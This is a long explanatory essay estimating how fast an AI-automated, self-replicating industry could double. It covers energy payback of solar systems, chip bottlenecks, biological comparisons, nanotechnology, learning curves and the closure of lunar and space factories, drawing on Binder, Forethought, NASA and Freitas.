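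Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and twice as well as the average worker, might do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But the price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the factory is expected to last for years. If that cost is normally spread over ten years and the number of robots has to double in one year, the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. Building factories quickly also costs more. For these reasons, Davidson and Hadshar raise their estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would make the engineering and management cheap.

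The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it appears, because Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the factory method. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on the robot method, and their conclusions vary between "on the order of a year" and "a few years". Binder's version is more reliable because it includes the mines, power plants and suppliers that a factory depends on, while theirs uses the ratio for manufacturing alone.

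### How fast robots are multiplying now

Actual robot numbers are growing much more slowly. The number of industrial robots in operation rose 9 percent in 2025, to 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026). At that rate, it would double in about eight years.

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing much faster, from a tiny base. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, up 432 percent on a year earlier, which is a doubling about every five months (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). But counts vary widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists estimates from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from China alone, and an industry report described in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) puts China's total above 40,000.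 IDC puts it at just over 19,000, or 77.9 percent of the world total (TechNode, *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1*, 2026).

Neither trend is strong evidence of how fast self-replicating industry could grow. Factories buy industrial robots only for jobs that are worth automating with today's software, so demand limits the number of robots more than the difficulty of making them does. The number of humanoids can grow quickly because their makers buy parts from an economy millions of times larger than the humanoid industry, which would no longer be possible once robots were a large share of industry.

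### Chips

Chip factories may be the hardest part of the economy to double every year. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung plant in the United States argues that AI able to do all white-collar work at ten times human speed would raise annual growth in chip output from 7 percent to only about 9 percent over the next two to three years. Growth in the most advanced chips would rise from 14 percent to at most about 18 percent. Capable humanoid robots would change little, because machines already do nearly everything in a modern plant except maintenance and repair.

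The engineer's reasons are mostly physical. A leading-edge plant takes two to four years to build. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest features, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for one. A wafer can spend months passing through thousands of steps, and a fault introduced at step 50 may not show up until step 350. Engineers therefore have to run real wafers, find the defects and try again, which has taken one or two years for each new generation of chips. The engineer calls the growth figures "ultimately a guess".

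Binder, replying to a similar objection under the name djbinder, said that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip industry can compensate for long lead times. Some arithmetic supports him. If the economy grows at 0.6 a year and a chip plant takes three years to start operating, about five plants must be under construction for every one in operation. An economy could sustain that ratio for something that makes up a few percent of its capital, but not for steel or electricity.

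The argument works only if industry can also expand the supply of lithography machines and their parts, and Binder said he had not looked at this in detail. Such a bottleneck may not show up in the 2017 tables because it falls within a broader industry. His later calculation adds a delay for testing and adjusting chip plants, which barely changes the overall growth rate.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the engineer is forecasting the first two or three years, starting from today's plants and suppliers, while Binder is describing an economy that has already rebuilt itself for growth. Chips could well slow the first few doublings without slowing the later ones. Many robots might also work with less advanced chips, which can be made without ASML's best machines.

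### Work that machines cannot do

Some tasks may be hard to automate, but Binder argues that people freed from the other tasks could do them. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. He expects AI to have mastered the remaining tasks by then.

This works for the first years of an industrial explosion but not for a Dyson swarm. Growing twentyfold takes only a little over four doublings. To multiply today's industry by 19 trillion without adding workers, the share of the work that needs a human would have to fall to about one part in 19 trillion. The later doublings therefore require effectively complete automation, including repairs and the handling of unexpected failures.

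Many economists expect AI to have far smaller effects. Jones and Tonetti emphasise "weak links", tasks that limit total output because doing more of other tasks cannot make up for them. In their model, output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher by 2060. They call these numbers very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly tasks are being automated. Binder also cites a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add about 1 percent to US output over a decade, but objects that it essentially holds AI at its 2023 abilities.

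The economists are mainly forecasting how fast automation will spread, while Binder asks what would follow if automation were complete. He accepts that full automation may not happen, but calls this "a claim about technology rather than economics". The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), criticized the analyses on much the same grounds, writing that they show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

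Slow adoption and regulation could also delay the start. Binder thinks neither would prevent an explosion for long, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than the others. This is a political judgement, and input-output tables are of little use for testing it.

### Better use of existing methods

Industry could double faster without new inventions, because companies chose today's methods when labour was expensive and capital was cheap, and the reverse would be true in an automated economy. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* recalculates the growth rate for methods better suited to cheap labour and expensive capital.

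Binder is most confident about removing things that exist only for human workers, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Removing these, running plants around the clock and building as fast as the best current projects brings the doubling time down to about nine and a half months. Rapid growth would also favor cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine built to last thirty years is a poor investment if the economy doubles every year, since by the end of its life it would be less than a billionth of the total stock.

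Older methods are faster still. The von Neumann growth rate of the US economy, if labour were free, has fallen by more than half since 1947, because companies have spent seventy years replacing workers with machinery. A steel mill from 1947 employed far more people than a modern one but tied up less capital per tonne, which allows faster growth when robots are cheap. Binder lets his model use any of the methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 products that are similar enough to compare. With only the most reliable comparisons, and without the costs of human workers, the modelled economy doubles in a little over seven months. Adding the remaining comparisons, better management and shorter-lived equipment reduces this to under five months.

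Binder's central range for the doubling time is four to eight months, provided the economy reinvests everything. At the middle of this range, industry on Earth could double as fast as the Mercury estimate requires. Binder does not think existing or historical methods can go much faster. He has not recalculated the cost of depleted ores for these methods, and some of the historical comparisons use inflation-adjusted prices instead of tonnes.

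## How much faster could replication become with better technology?

Binder's range of four to eight months assumes production methods that industry has already used somewhere. He doubts that an automated economy would keep to them for long, because within a few doublings AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones and could invent better methods. In the fourth part of his series, he therefore drops this restriction and works out how fast an economy could double its power supply on Earth with a design limited only by known physics and what decades of engineering progress could achieve.

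### Energy payback as a speed limit

Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so that its energy payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on these panels, and spends all their output on making more, can add at most a tenth to its power supply each day. For a payback time P, the limits are

growth rate ≤ 1 / P

doubling time ≥ ln 2 × P ≈ 0.69 P

so these panels cannot double in less than about a week. The limit holds even if robots, factories and land cost nothing. An economy could outrun it for a while by using energy more efficiently, but not for many doublings.

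Today's large silicon solar farms take about a year to pay back their energy, which rules out doubling in much less than eight months.

Other industries also have payback times, measured in their own products. A steel mill, for example, contains steel, and so do the machines that built it. Binder calculates these times from the 2017 tables, assuming that robots do the work and plants run around the clock. The payback time is 19 days for steelmaking and 29 days for the machine-tool industry. For electricity generation, it would be 1.6 years if solar farms replaced fossil fuels, so energy is the first thing to speed up.

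### A power system built to last one year

The payback time of a solar panel depends on three quantities:

P = (mass per square metre × energy to make each kilogram) / (average power per square metre)

Engineers have little room to reduce the energy per kilogram. The thermodynamic minimum for turning ore into a finished material is between a few and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram for most materials. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, and decades of effort have barely improved on that. Copper is much further from its minimum, but mainly because miners have to crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

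Binder reduces the mass instead. His panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would unroll over the ground and staple down. Inside it are two layers of perovskite, a family of light-absorbing crystals, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Making a square metre takes about 4.1 megajoules, nearly half of it for the plastic. In a sunny place, the film would supply about 40 watts, averaged over day and night, so its payback time is

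4.1 × 10^6 J ÷ 40 W ≈ 100,000 seconds, or 1.2 days.

Laboratories have already made small cells of this type that are somewhat more efficient than the film needs to be, but nobody produces them at scale.

The film can be this light because it only has to last a year. Most of the mass of today's panels is there to keep them working outdoors for decades, which is of little use in an economy that doubles every few months.

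Industry also needs power at night and in places far from the panels. Binder's system sends it along bare aluminium lines on steel towers and stores it in iron-air batteries, which rust iron to release energy and turn the rust back into iron to store it. These batteries return only about 55 percent of the energy put into them, but lithium-ion batteries would need roughly ten times as much material for the same storage.

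With storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, the system takes 0.90 megajoules to build for each watt it delivers, so it delivers as much energy as it took to build in 10.4 days. Nearly two-thirds of the construction energy goes into cables, towers and converters. Without batteries, the time rises to 12.3 days, because a line that carries power only by day needs about two and a half times as much conductor. If every material took only the thermodynamic minimum energy to make, the time for the system with storage would fall to 3.4 days. Better chemical processing could not shorten this further without a lighter design.

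Binder developed the design with the help of the AI model Claude, and warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously. The battery's catalyst is one weak point, since it has to work for a year but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. A simpler catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency to about 50 percent, which would not change the result much. A payback time of around ten days seems fairly robust, because the energy requirement is spread across many components, so an error in one has a limited effect.

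Nuclear and fossil-fuel plants could also have payback times of days or weeks in principle. Binder prefers solar because nuclear plants are large and slow to build, while fossil fuels are finite and warm the climate.

### Why young factories make growth expensive

The payback calculation ignores when industry spends the energy. In an economy growing at a rate r, energy spent L days before a panel starts working counts e^(rL) times as much as energy spent on the day it starts, because the earlier energy could have been used for growth in the meantime. The five-year lag slows the Mercury project for the same reason. In Binder's system the average lag is only 2.4 days, much of it spent waiting for sunrise after installation. This lag raises the minimum doubling time from 7.2 days to 8.7. He assumes the factories stand next to one another, robots are plentiful and materials never sit in a warehouse.

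Building the factories also takes energy. One example is the cell that smelts aluminium for the power lines, a steel tank in which an electric current separates the metal from its oxide. Building Binder's version takes about 2.6 million megajoules. It produces 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes 62 million megajoules at 76 megajoules per kilogram. Building the cell therefore adds only about 4 percent to the energy needed for a year's aluminium.

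In an economy that doubles every 13 days, the average cell is only about 19 days old and has made about 42 tonnes of aluminium. Spreading the 2.6 million megajoules needed to build the cell over that metal adds 63 megajoules per kilogram, which raises the energy needed to make aluminium from 76 megajoules per kilogram to about 139. The cell will go on to make far more metal, but industry has to build all the cells for the next doubling from what it produces now.

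For any machine, the energy cost of its product rises by a factor of

1 + r × b,

where b is the breakeven time, in which the machine's products take as much energy to make as the machine did. For the smelting cell, b is 16 days. A plant that makes silicon power electronics has a breakeven time of 151 days, so rapid growth makes its products about nine times as expensive in energy. Fortunately, the system needs very little silicon.

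Adding up all 36 processes for the 1,000-kilometre system with storage gives a payback time, in days, of

P = 10.4 + 154 r.

The growth rate r cannot exceed 1/P, where P is the payback time, but P rises with r. Solving for both gives a growth rate of about 5.4 percent a day, a payback time of 19 days and a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for factory construction time and other delays raises the doubling time to 16 days.

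The table gives the same steps for four designs, with all times in days. The last three columns show the shortest possible doubling time.

| Design | Energy payback time | From payback alone | With factories | With factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on the spot, no storage | 1.7 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Power used on the spot, with storage | 4.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km of transmission, no storage | 12.3 | 8.5 | 19 | 23 |
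| 1,000 km of transmission, with storage | 10.4 | 7.2 | 13 | 16 |

Factories account for most of the time in the first row. They stand idle at night, so industry needs more of them. Panels that more quickly generated the energy needed to make them would help little unless the factories also became lighter.

The factory estimates are less certain than those for the panels. Claude estimated what each plant would contain and how long it would take to build. Most of the plants take two to three weeks, far less than the 168 days Tesla's Shanghai factory took. But the doubling time is not very sensitive to construction time. For the 1,000-kilometre system with storage, the same equation would give a doubling time of about a month if every plant took 168 days to build, and about seven weeks if every plant took a year.

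Heavier plants have a similar effect. Binder repeated the calculation without construction delays, assuming as much capital as today's factories and their suppliers use, and got a minimum doubling time of 32 days. Long waits between factories matter less, since allowing twelve days for every step in the supply chain still gives a doubling time of at most about a month. If energy were the only limit, industry could therefore probably double every month or two, even if Binder is too optimistic about several of his inputs.

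### Robots, chips and the rest of the economy

This limits how fast the power supply can grow, and the rest of the economy may grow more slowly. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics.

Binder's own tables suggest that the gap could be large. In an economy using today's fuels, the industry with the longest payback time is oil and gas extraction, at 40 days, which alone would allow a doubling every four weeks. The whole economy takes about seven months to double in his calculation, because each industry also needs the products of all the others. Making energy free would shorten this only to about five and a half months, because the industries that make machinery and steel would then limit growth. Doubling in weeks would therefore require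 redesigning most of industry as thoroughly as Binder redesigned the power system, which he hasn't attempted.

Chips are one reason this may be difficult. If a wafer takes three months to pass through a plant, and the economy doubles every 16 days, resources put into the wafer at the start could instead have grown about fiftyfold by the time it is finished. Chipmakers could shorten the process, or robots could use simpler chips. Binder makes a similar compromise in the power system. Silicon carbide would make better switches for his converters, but its crystals grow too slowly, so he uses ordinary silicon and accepts a heavier converter.

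An Earth-based power system would also run out of room. Solar panels covering all the land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, some 300 times the world's present energy supply, or a little over eight doublings. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, which the perovskite layers contain, would run out much sooner, at around 100 terawatts. Seawater holds plenty of iodine, and panels without caesium should be possible. But at one doubling every 16 days, industry would use up all the land in less than five months, with most of the 44 doublings still to come.

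### What living things show

Some organisms copy themselves much faster than Binder's power system could. According to *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis* (2015), a strain of photosynthetic bacteria doubled in 1.9 hours on light and carbon dioxide. This required water at 41°C, constant light, and air with about 75 times the usual amount of carbon dioxide. *Genomic analysis and biochemical profiling of an unaxenic strain of Synechococcus sp* (2022) gives a doubling time of 1.5 hours for the same strain, and between 2 and 12 hours for several others.

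In Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar look at animals instead, because bacteria may be too simple to build anything complicated. They estimate that a pair of fruit flies could become about 200 adults in eight days, which is roughly one doubling a day. Rats double in about six weeks in good conditions. Since both animals have brains and can respond to what they sense, Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as a reasonable guess at the shortest possible doubling time for self-replicating machines. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* similarly argues that if complex organisms can copy themselves in days, an economy that copies itself every few months may be a conservative guess.

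In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research group Epoch AI accepts the fruit fly as proof that physical things can double very quickly, but considers it weak evidence about AI-run industry, because people can keep proposing different comparisons without settling which is relevant. Epoch AI prefers detailed engineering studies, and Binder's solar design is the only public one it could find that starts from explicit assumptions about AI.

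One reason industry might be slower than animals is that most organisms eat food that other organisms have already made, as a forum user called lorentz manifold points out in a reply to Forethought. It is as if a factory could pick up finished components lying around. The user estimates that growing this way takes about 1 megajoule per kilogram, compared with about 100 for industrial equipment, which has to be made from rock.

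Plants and photosynthetic bacteria make their own food, which weakens the original claim that ready-made food explains the speed. When another user raised duckweed, a tiny floating plant, lorentz manifold answered that it doubles in about one to five days and has almost no stem or roots to maintain. The point about rock still stands, because duckweed takes its carbon from the air and its minerals from the water, so it doesn't have to break down rock or smelt aluminium.

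lorentz manifold also offers a rough way to estimate the doubling time of machinery. Today's equipment takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram to make and handles between 1 and 10 watts per kilogram. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the time a machine needs to process enough energy to make its own weight in new equipment. The reply puts this at several months to a year, although the stated range works out to between four months and three years.

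Binder's film takes about 40 megajoules per kilogram to make, which is not much less, but it delivers about 400 watts per kilogram. So most of the difference between months and days comes from thinness. Thinness probably also helps the bacteria, which can keep doubling every two hours only while the culture is sparse enough for light to reach nearly every cell.

Perhaps industry could use biology directly. Engineers might breed small creatures that multiply as fast as fruit flies, then convert them into larger biological robots, much as metamorphosis turns a maggot into a fly. The robots could then build ordinary mines and factories. But the creatures would need food, and growing it would take land and sunlight. Binder adds that algae cannot generate electricity, form large stable structures or carry energy over long distances. The biological examples make it implausible that a general law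 forbids replication in days, but they are weak evidence of how quickly a steelworks or a chip plant can copy itself.

### Would nanotechnology be faster?

Nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, could in theory allow replication in under a minute. Freitas and Merkle (2004) calculated in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that a microscopic factory made of specialised molecular mills could copy itself in one second. A factory of the same size made of general-purpose robotic arms would take 40 seconds. They also cite estimates of about three and five seconds from Eric Drexler, whose book *Nanosystems* supplied many of their inputs.

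These times come from counting atoms and the movements needed to put each one in place. Freitas and Merkle note that power and heat impose further limits, and they leave a fuller analysis for later work. If new machinery took 100 megajoules per kilogram, a one-kilogram factory copying itself every second would need 100 million watts, which is all the sunlight falling on half a square kilometre of a sunny place, averaged over day and night. Even with a tenth of that energy, the factory would need far more collecting area than it could build for itself in a second, so the doubling time would depend on the collectors and hardly at all on the speed of the mills.

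Davidson and Hadshar nevertheless expect machines to become smaller as industry looks for ways to grow faster. A small object has more surface for its mass, so it can take in material and lose heat more quickly. lorentz manifold objects that this advantage disappears once the machines pile up. Those in the middle can lose heat only through their neighbours, so the pile cools no better than one large machine of the same shape. Large machines can also be spread out flat, as factories already are.

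Another argument in the reply is about specialisation. An excavator can use nearly all its mass for digging because other equipment makes its fuel and spare parts. A microbe has to carry everything it needs to copy itself, and most of that is idle at any given moment. All of its parts also have to survive the same conditions, so a machine made of proteins cannot work inside a steel furnace. These are strong objections to swarms of tiny machines that each copy themselves unaided, but weaker objections to the designs that Freitas and Merkle describe, in which specialised mills make parts for one another.

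Binder leaves nanotechnology out of his design but thinks it would face many of the same limits. Power lines made by nanomachines would still need enough metal to carry the current, and chemical bonds would still limit how much energy a battery can hold. A nanotechnological economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would therefore take weeks to double. If it could do everything next to its solar panels, the panels' thickness would become the main limit, and Binder cannot rule out doubling times of several days. Nanotechnology might thus make replication a few times faster than in his conventional designs, but copying would still take far longer than seconds.

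### Learning on the way

Industry would reach these speeds gradually. Costs tend to fall as an industry produces more, a pattern economists describe with learning curves (also called experience curves). Forethought uses these curves to estimate how quickly replication would speed up. If robots cost half as much to make, the same resources produce twice as many, and the growth rate doubles.

Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy learning curve for robots, so they looked at other industries. Across the whole economy, output has to double about three times before costs halve. Estimates for chemicals and energy are as high as ten doublings. Computer chips, a famous exception, have needed only about a fifth of a doubling. For robots, they expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

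Suppose the first three doublings take a year each, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three then take three years in total, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months. The total approaches six years but never reaches it. Taken literally, this means infinite growth within six years, so the pattern must break down at some point.

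The doubling time would stop falling when it reached the minimum set by energy payback, or earlier if chips or machinery set a longer minimum. The table shows how long 44 doublings would take if the first took a year and nothing else interfered. Without learning, they would take 44 years.

| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | If it cannot fall below three months | If it cannot fall below 16 days |
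|---|---|---|
| One | 12 years | 3.7 years |
| Three | 14 years | 7 years |
| Five | 16 years | 10.5 years |

If replication time can fall no lower than three months, the rate of learning changes the total time by only a few years, because industry spends most of that time replicating at its maximum speed. Slow learning can nearly triple the total time if the minimum replication time is 16 days.

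Davidson and Hadshar calculate how far learning could shorten industry's doubling time on Earth. Companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when they wrote, and they estimate that the planet has enough sunlight for about 10^14, or thirty more doublings. If the doubling time halved with every five doublings, it would fall from one year to a few days. If it halved with every three, it would fall to a few hours, and if it halved with every one, to less than a second. Nothing could build a robot in less than a second, but they take the calculation as a sign that industry could double as fast as fruit flies or rats before it filled the Earth.

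This probably overstates how much learning there would be. Humanoid robots have thirty doublings ahead of them only because there are so few now. Power plants, mines and steelworks are already large industries, and the power supply could double only about eight times before solar panels covered all the land. Eight doublings would cut a doubling time of one year to about two months if it halved every three doublings, or to about four months if it halved every five. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some other type of equipment could improve more slowly than robots and limit the growth of everything else.

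Lower costs also do little to shorten delays. If equipment in Binder's one-industry model became eight times as productive for its cost and the half-year lag stayed the same, the doubling time would fall from 14 months to just under four. An eightfold drop would have brought it to a little under two. To keep halving the doubling time, industry would have to build factories faster as well as more cheaply.

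## Could a self-copying factory work away from Earth?

Earth has room for only about eight more doublings of its power supply, so most of the growth towards a Dyson swarm would have to happen on other bodies or in orbit. A factory there would have to bring or build its own suppliers. Engineers have studied such factories since about 1980, mostly for the Moon, and nobody has found a law of physics that forbids them. The designs differ mainly in how much the factory makes from local rock and how much it can do without people.

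### Why 96 percent is not enough

A factory's closure is the share of its parts that it can make from local materials. Suppose a 100-tonne factory on the Moon doubles every year and makes 96 percent of its mass locally. Each new tonne of equipment then needs 40 kilograms from Earth, or only four tonnes of cargo in the first year, but imports double each year too.

| Year | New equipment (tonnes) | Imports at 96 percent closure (tonnes) | Imports at 99.6 percent closure (tonnes) |
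|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 51,200 | 2,050 | 205 |
| 20 | 52 million | 2.1 million | 210,000 |
| 30 | 54 billion | 2.1 billion | 215 million |

Rockets carried 16,200 tonnes of payload into space between 1990 and 2010, according to *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021). At 96 percent closure, the factory would have to import more than that in its thirteenth year alone. Cutting the imported share from 4 percent to 0.4 percent would delay that point by little more than three doublings. If Earth could send at most 1,000 tonnes a year, exponential growth would end in the ninth year, and the factory would add 25,000 tonnes a year from then on.

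A swarm needs much higher closure than a lunar colony. If industry turned half of Mercury into collectors and 4 percent of their mass came from Earth, the imports would total about a thousandth of Earth's mass. To keep imports below a million tonnes, the imported share would have to be less than one part in a hundred trillion. Closure therefore has to become effectively complete eventually, although other factories in space could supply the missing parts.

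*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, describes what complete closure requires. The factory must make every kind of part it contains, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. It also needs enough energy and a way to control all the work. Engineers would have to correct the design repeatedly, because a machine added to make one missing part may contain other parts that the factory cannot make. If each missing part leads on average to less than one further missing part, the list of missing parts eventually ends. Earth's industry shows that it can end, but the study team did not know how small a complete set of machines could be.

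The 96 percent figure is the top of a 90 to 96 percent range that Freitas and Gilbreath quote from earlier studies. Those studies were about plants that would make particular products in space, not copies of themselves, so they are weak evidence that a self-copying factory could reach the same level.

### The parts and chemicals that are hardest to make

Engineers sometimes call the missing parts "vitamins", because a factory needs only small amounts of them but cannot grow without them. Typical examples are computer chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. They weigh little, so early on, sending them from Earth is cheaper than sending the machines that make them.

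Robert Freitas, who worked on the NASA study, had already encountered the problem with chips. His figures in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) imply that a robot doing heavy industrial work could produce its own weight in parts in about a week, while a robot making chips would take about 32 years. A factory needs far fewer kilograms of chips than of steel, so this is less of an obstacle than it sounds. If chips were a thousandth of the factory's mass and the factory doubled every year, the chip-making robots would be only about 2 percent of its mass. But this estimate leaves out the clean rooms and lithography machines, which a small factory would need even if it used very few chips.

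The same difficulty arises with other equipment. Freitas calculated that his probe should carry 111 kilograms of metalworking machinery, but he raised this to a tonne because a smaller set probably would not work.

Reagents, the chemicals that separate useful elements from rock, are another difficulty. The NASA team planned to dissolve lunar soil in hydrofluoric acid, but the soil contains only about 55 parts per million of hydrogen and 174 of fluorine, the two elements in the acid. A plant can recycle most of its acid, but every new plant needs its own stock of reagents, which can be large. Freitas cites a design for an aluminium refinery in which process chemicals make up 13 percent of the mass.

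Ice at the Moon's poles eases this problem because it contains hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the Moon has every element industry needs. But the supply of ice is limited. Shubov cites estimates of 430 to 660 million tonnes, which would contain 48 to 73 million tonnes of hydrogen. If hydrogen were 1 percent of the factory's mass, a 100-tonne seed could double about 26 times before it used up the hydrogen in the ice.

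Mercury may be a better source of reagents. According to Shubov, it has at least 9 billion tonnes of ice in its polar craters, and graphite makes up 1 to 3 percent of its surface material. Even with twenty times as much ice, the industry could double only four or five more times, so a very large industry would have to use almost no hydrogen or bring it from farther out in the solar system.

### Matching the factory to the rock

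The choice of materials can change the amount of digging enormously. For each element, the rock needed to make one tonne of factory is

R = (element's share of the factory) / (element's share of the rock × fraction extracted).

In Freitas's figures, copper makes up about 1.4 percent of the materials American industry uses but only 14 parts per million of lunar soil. If refineries recover 93 percent of it, a factory with that 1.4 percent share of copper needs about 1,000 tonnes of soil for each tonne of its own mass. The NASA design instead uses aluminium wire insulated with spun basalt, and aluminium makes up nearly 7 percent of the soil.

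The team assumed that the same soil could pass through every extraction process in turn, so the total depends only on the hardest element to obtain. They compared three lists of materials and got these results for complete closure.

| Materials in the factory | Number of elements | Lunar soil per tonne of factory |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as US industry | 84 | 2,984 tonnes |
| Average materials people use, excluding fuel | 28 | 1,631 tonnes |
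| NASA's lunar factory | 18 | 45 tonnes |

To produce 100 tonnes a year, NASA's factory would have to process about 4,500 tonnes of soil, or nearly 300,000 tonnes with the American mix. All three lists reach 90 percent closure with only 2 to 14 tonnes of soil per tonne of factory, so most of the digging is for the last few percent. Freitas and Zachary (1981) conclude that it may be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 percent and import the rest.

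These results are probably optimistic. They assume that refineries recover 93 percent of every element, even those present at only a few parts per billion. They also count materials instead of finished parts, so they don't show whether a factory could turn its silicon into working chips. Still, the calculation gives good reason to think that a factory in space would use different materials from one on Earth.

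### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA team designed a circular factory 120 metres across, which would grow outwards from a 100-tonne seed. Robots would first use focused sunlight to melt the soil into basalt slabs for a floor. Others would dig soil around the edge and bring it to chemical plants for refining. The factory would cast and machine the refined materials into parts, then assemble the parts into new equipment. Solar cells mounted above the factory like a roof would power it.

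The design called for the factory to make another 100 tonnes of equipment in a year. The team chose one year as a trial value, then estimated how much equipment the factory would need to meet it. The estimates add up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, consistent with the 100 they had chosen, and the factory would need between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts of power. At the nominal 1.7 megawatts, making a kilogram of new factory takes about 540 megajoules, roughly five times as much as making a kilogram of industrial equipment on Earth.

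A year here means a working year, equal to two calendar years in the growth table, probably because a solar-powered factory would be idle during the two-week lunar night. The table gives two growth rates. In the slower case, each factory builds its own copy. In the faster case, all the factories work together on one new factory at a time, so N factories finish the next one in 1/N of a year, and it can start helping immediately.

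| Calendar years | Working years | Output if each builds its own copy (tonnes a year) | Output if they work together (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| 20 | 10 | 51,200 | 1.2 million |
| 36 | 18 | 13 million | 3.7 billion |

The claim in Freitas and Gilbreath that output could exceed 4 billion tonnes a year after 18 years assumes the faster case and counts time in working years. The table gives slightly less than 4 billion. The faster case uses the same continuous compounding as Binder's model of an automated economy, which gives a doubling time of ln 2, or 0.69, working years (about 17 calendar months).

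The Mercury estimate requires equipment to double every eight and a half months, rather than every 17. Armstrong and Sandberg propose that collectors in orbit beam power to the factory through the night, which would cut the doubling time to about eight months. That figure is only as reliable as the team's assumed one-year replication time.

The factory would eventually run out of ground too. As it spreads, newer sections surround older ones and leave them no room to build, so unless materials can move freely through the whole site, exponential growth gives way to slower growth around the edge. Freitas and Gilbreath think better transport could prevent this slowdown. One seed would need about 31 doublings to become the roughly 3 billion seeds that would cover the Moon. Together they would supply around 5 × 10^15 watts, and reaching the Sun's output would take another 36 doublings.

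### Why Freitas's probe takes 500 years

The probe that Freitas described in 1980 would copy itself far more slowly. It would travel to another star and land a 443-tonne seed on a moon of a giant planet. (The NASA study gives 433 tonnes, apparently by mistake.) Over 500 years, the seed would grow into a 346,000-tonne factory, which would spend another 500 years building one new starship and its fuel.

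Freitas chose the 500 years in advance and worked out the growth rate from that. The seed grows by 1.3 percent a year, doubling every 52 years. This is slow even compared with ordinary economic growth, but his assumptions about refining would not allow it to grow much faster. He assumes that each tonne of new factory requires about 27,000 tonnes of rock, and that each tonne of refinery can process about 2,000 tonnes of rock a year. A refinery would therefore take 13 years to process enough rock for its own weight in new equipment. Refineries make up only about a sixth of the factory, so reproducing the whole factory takes much longer.

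Much of the difference from NASA's 45 tonnes of soil comes from the materials Freitas wanted to use. His seed uses the same mix of materials as American industry, including many rare elements, and he counts separate rock for each element instead of extracting them all from the same rock. The starship is even harder to supply. Two-thirds of the rock its builders dig up is for molybdenum, which makes up less than two parts per million of the rock.

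The 500 years of growth still save time, because the seed alone would need 390,000 years to build the starship. If the factory instead kept growing for another 500 years, it could then build three starships every two years.

Chip production nearly made the design unworkable, because making the factory's computers at the required rate would have taken 709 tonnes of chip-making robots, well over the mass of the whole seed. Freitas solved this by having some general-purpose machines copy themselves for 267 years before switching to electronics. Modern computers do far more work per kilogram, so the problem would be smaller now. But the same method of multiplying the easily copied machines before starting on the difficult products might also suit a factory that doubles in months.

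### Starting with twelve tonnes

Metzger and colleagues, all then at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, propose starting with equipment that cannot copy itself. The first set weighs about 7.7 tonnes and includes five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. They compare the equipment's later development to advancing from the machines of the 1700s to modern ones within a few decades.

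The second generation is worse than the first because the refinery can make only impure alloys, so parts have to be heavier to be strong enough. Later generations gradually improve.

| Generation | Mass compared with the first | Electronics made on the Moon | Who controls the robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | People, mostly on Earth |
| 2 and 2.5 | 2.5 times | None, then a few crude components | People on Earth |
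| 3 | 1.5 times | 90 percent | People on Earth, with trials of autonomy |
| 4 | 1 | 95 percent | Robots under close supervision |
| 5 | 1 | 99 percent | Robots under loose supervision |
| 6 | 1 | 100 percent | Robots, almost entirely |

In the model, a new generation starts every two years, and the landings are spread over about 20 years. In the fast version, rockets land 41 tonnes in total, and the Moon ends up with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. In the slow version, the factory limits its growth until it can make its own electronics. This reduces the mass sent from Earth to 12 tonnes, but the industry ends up with only 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. Metzger and colleagues estimate that limiting growth delays the benefits by about eight years.

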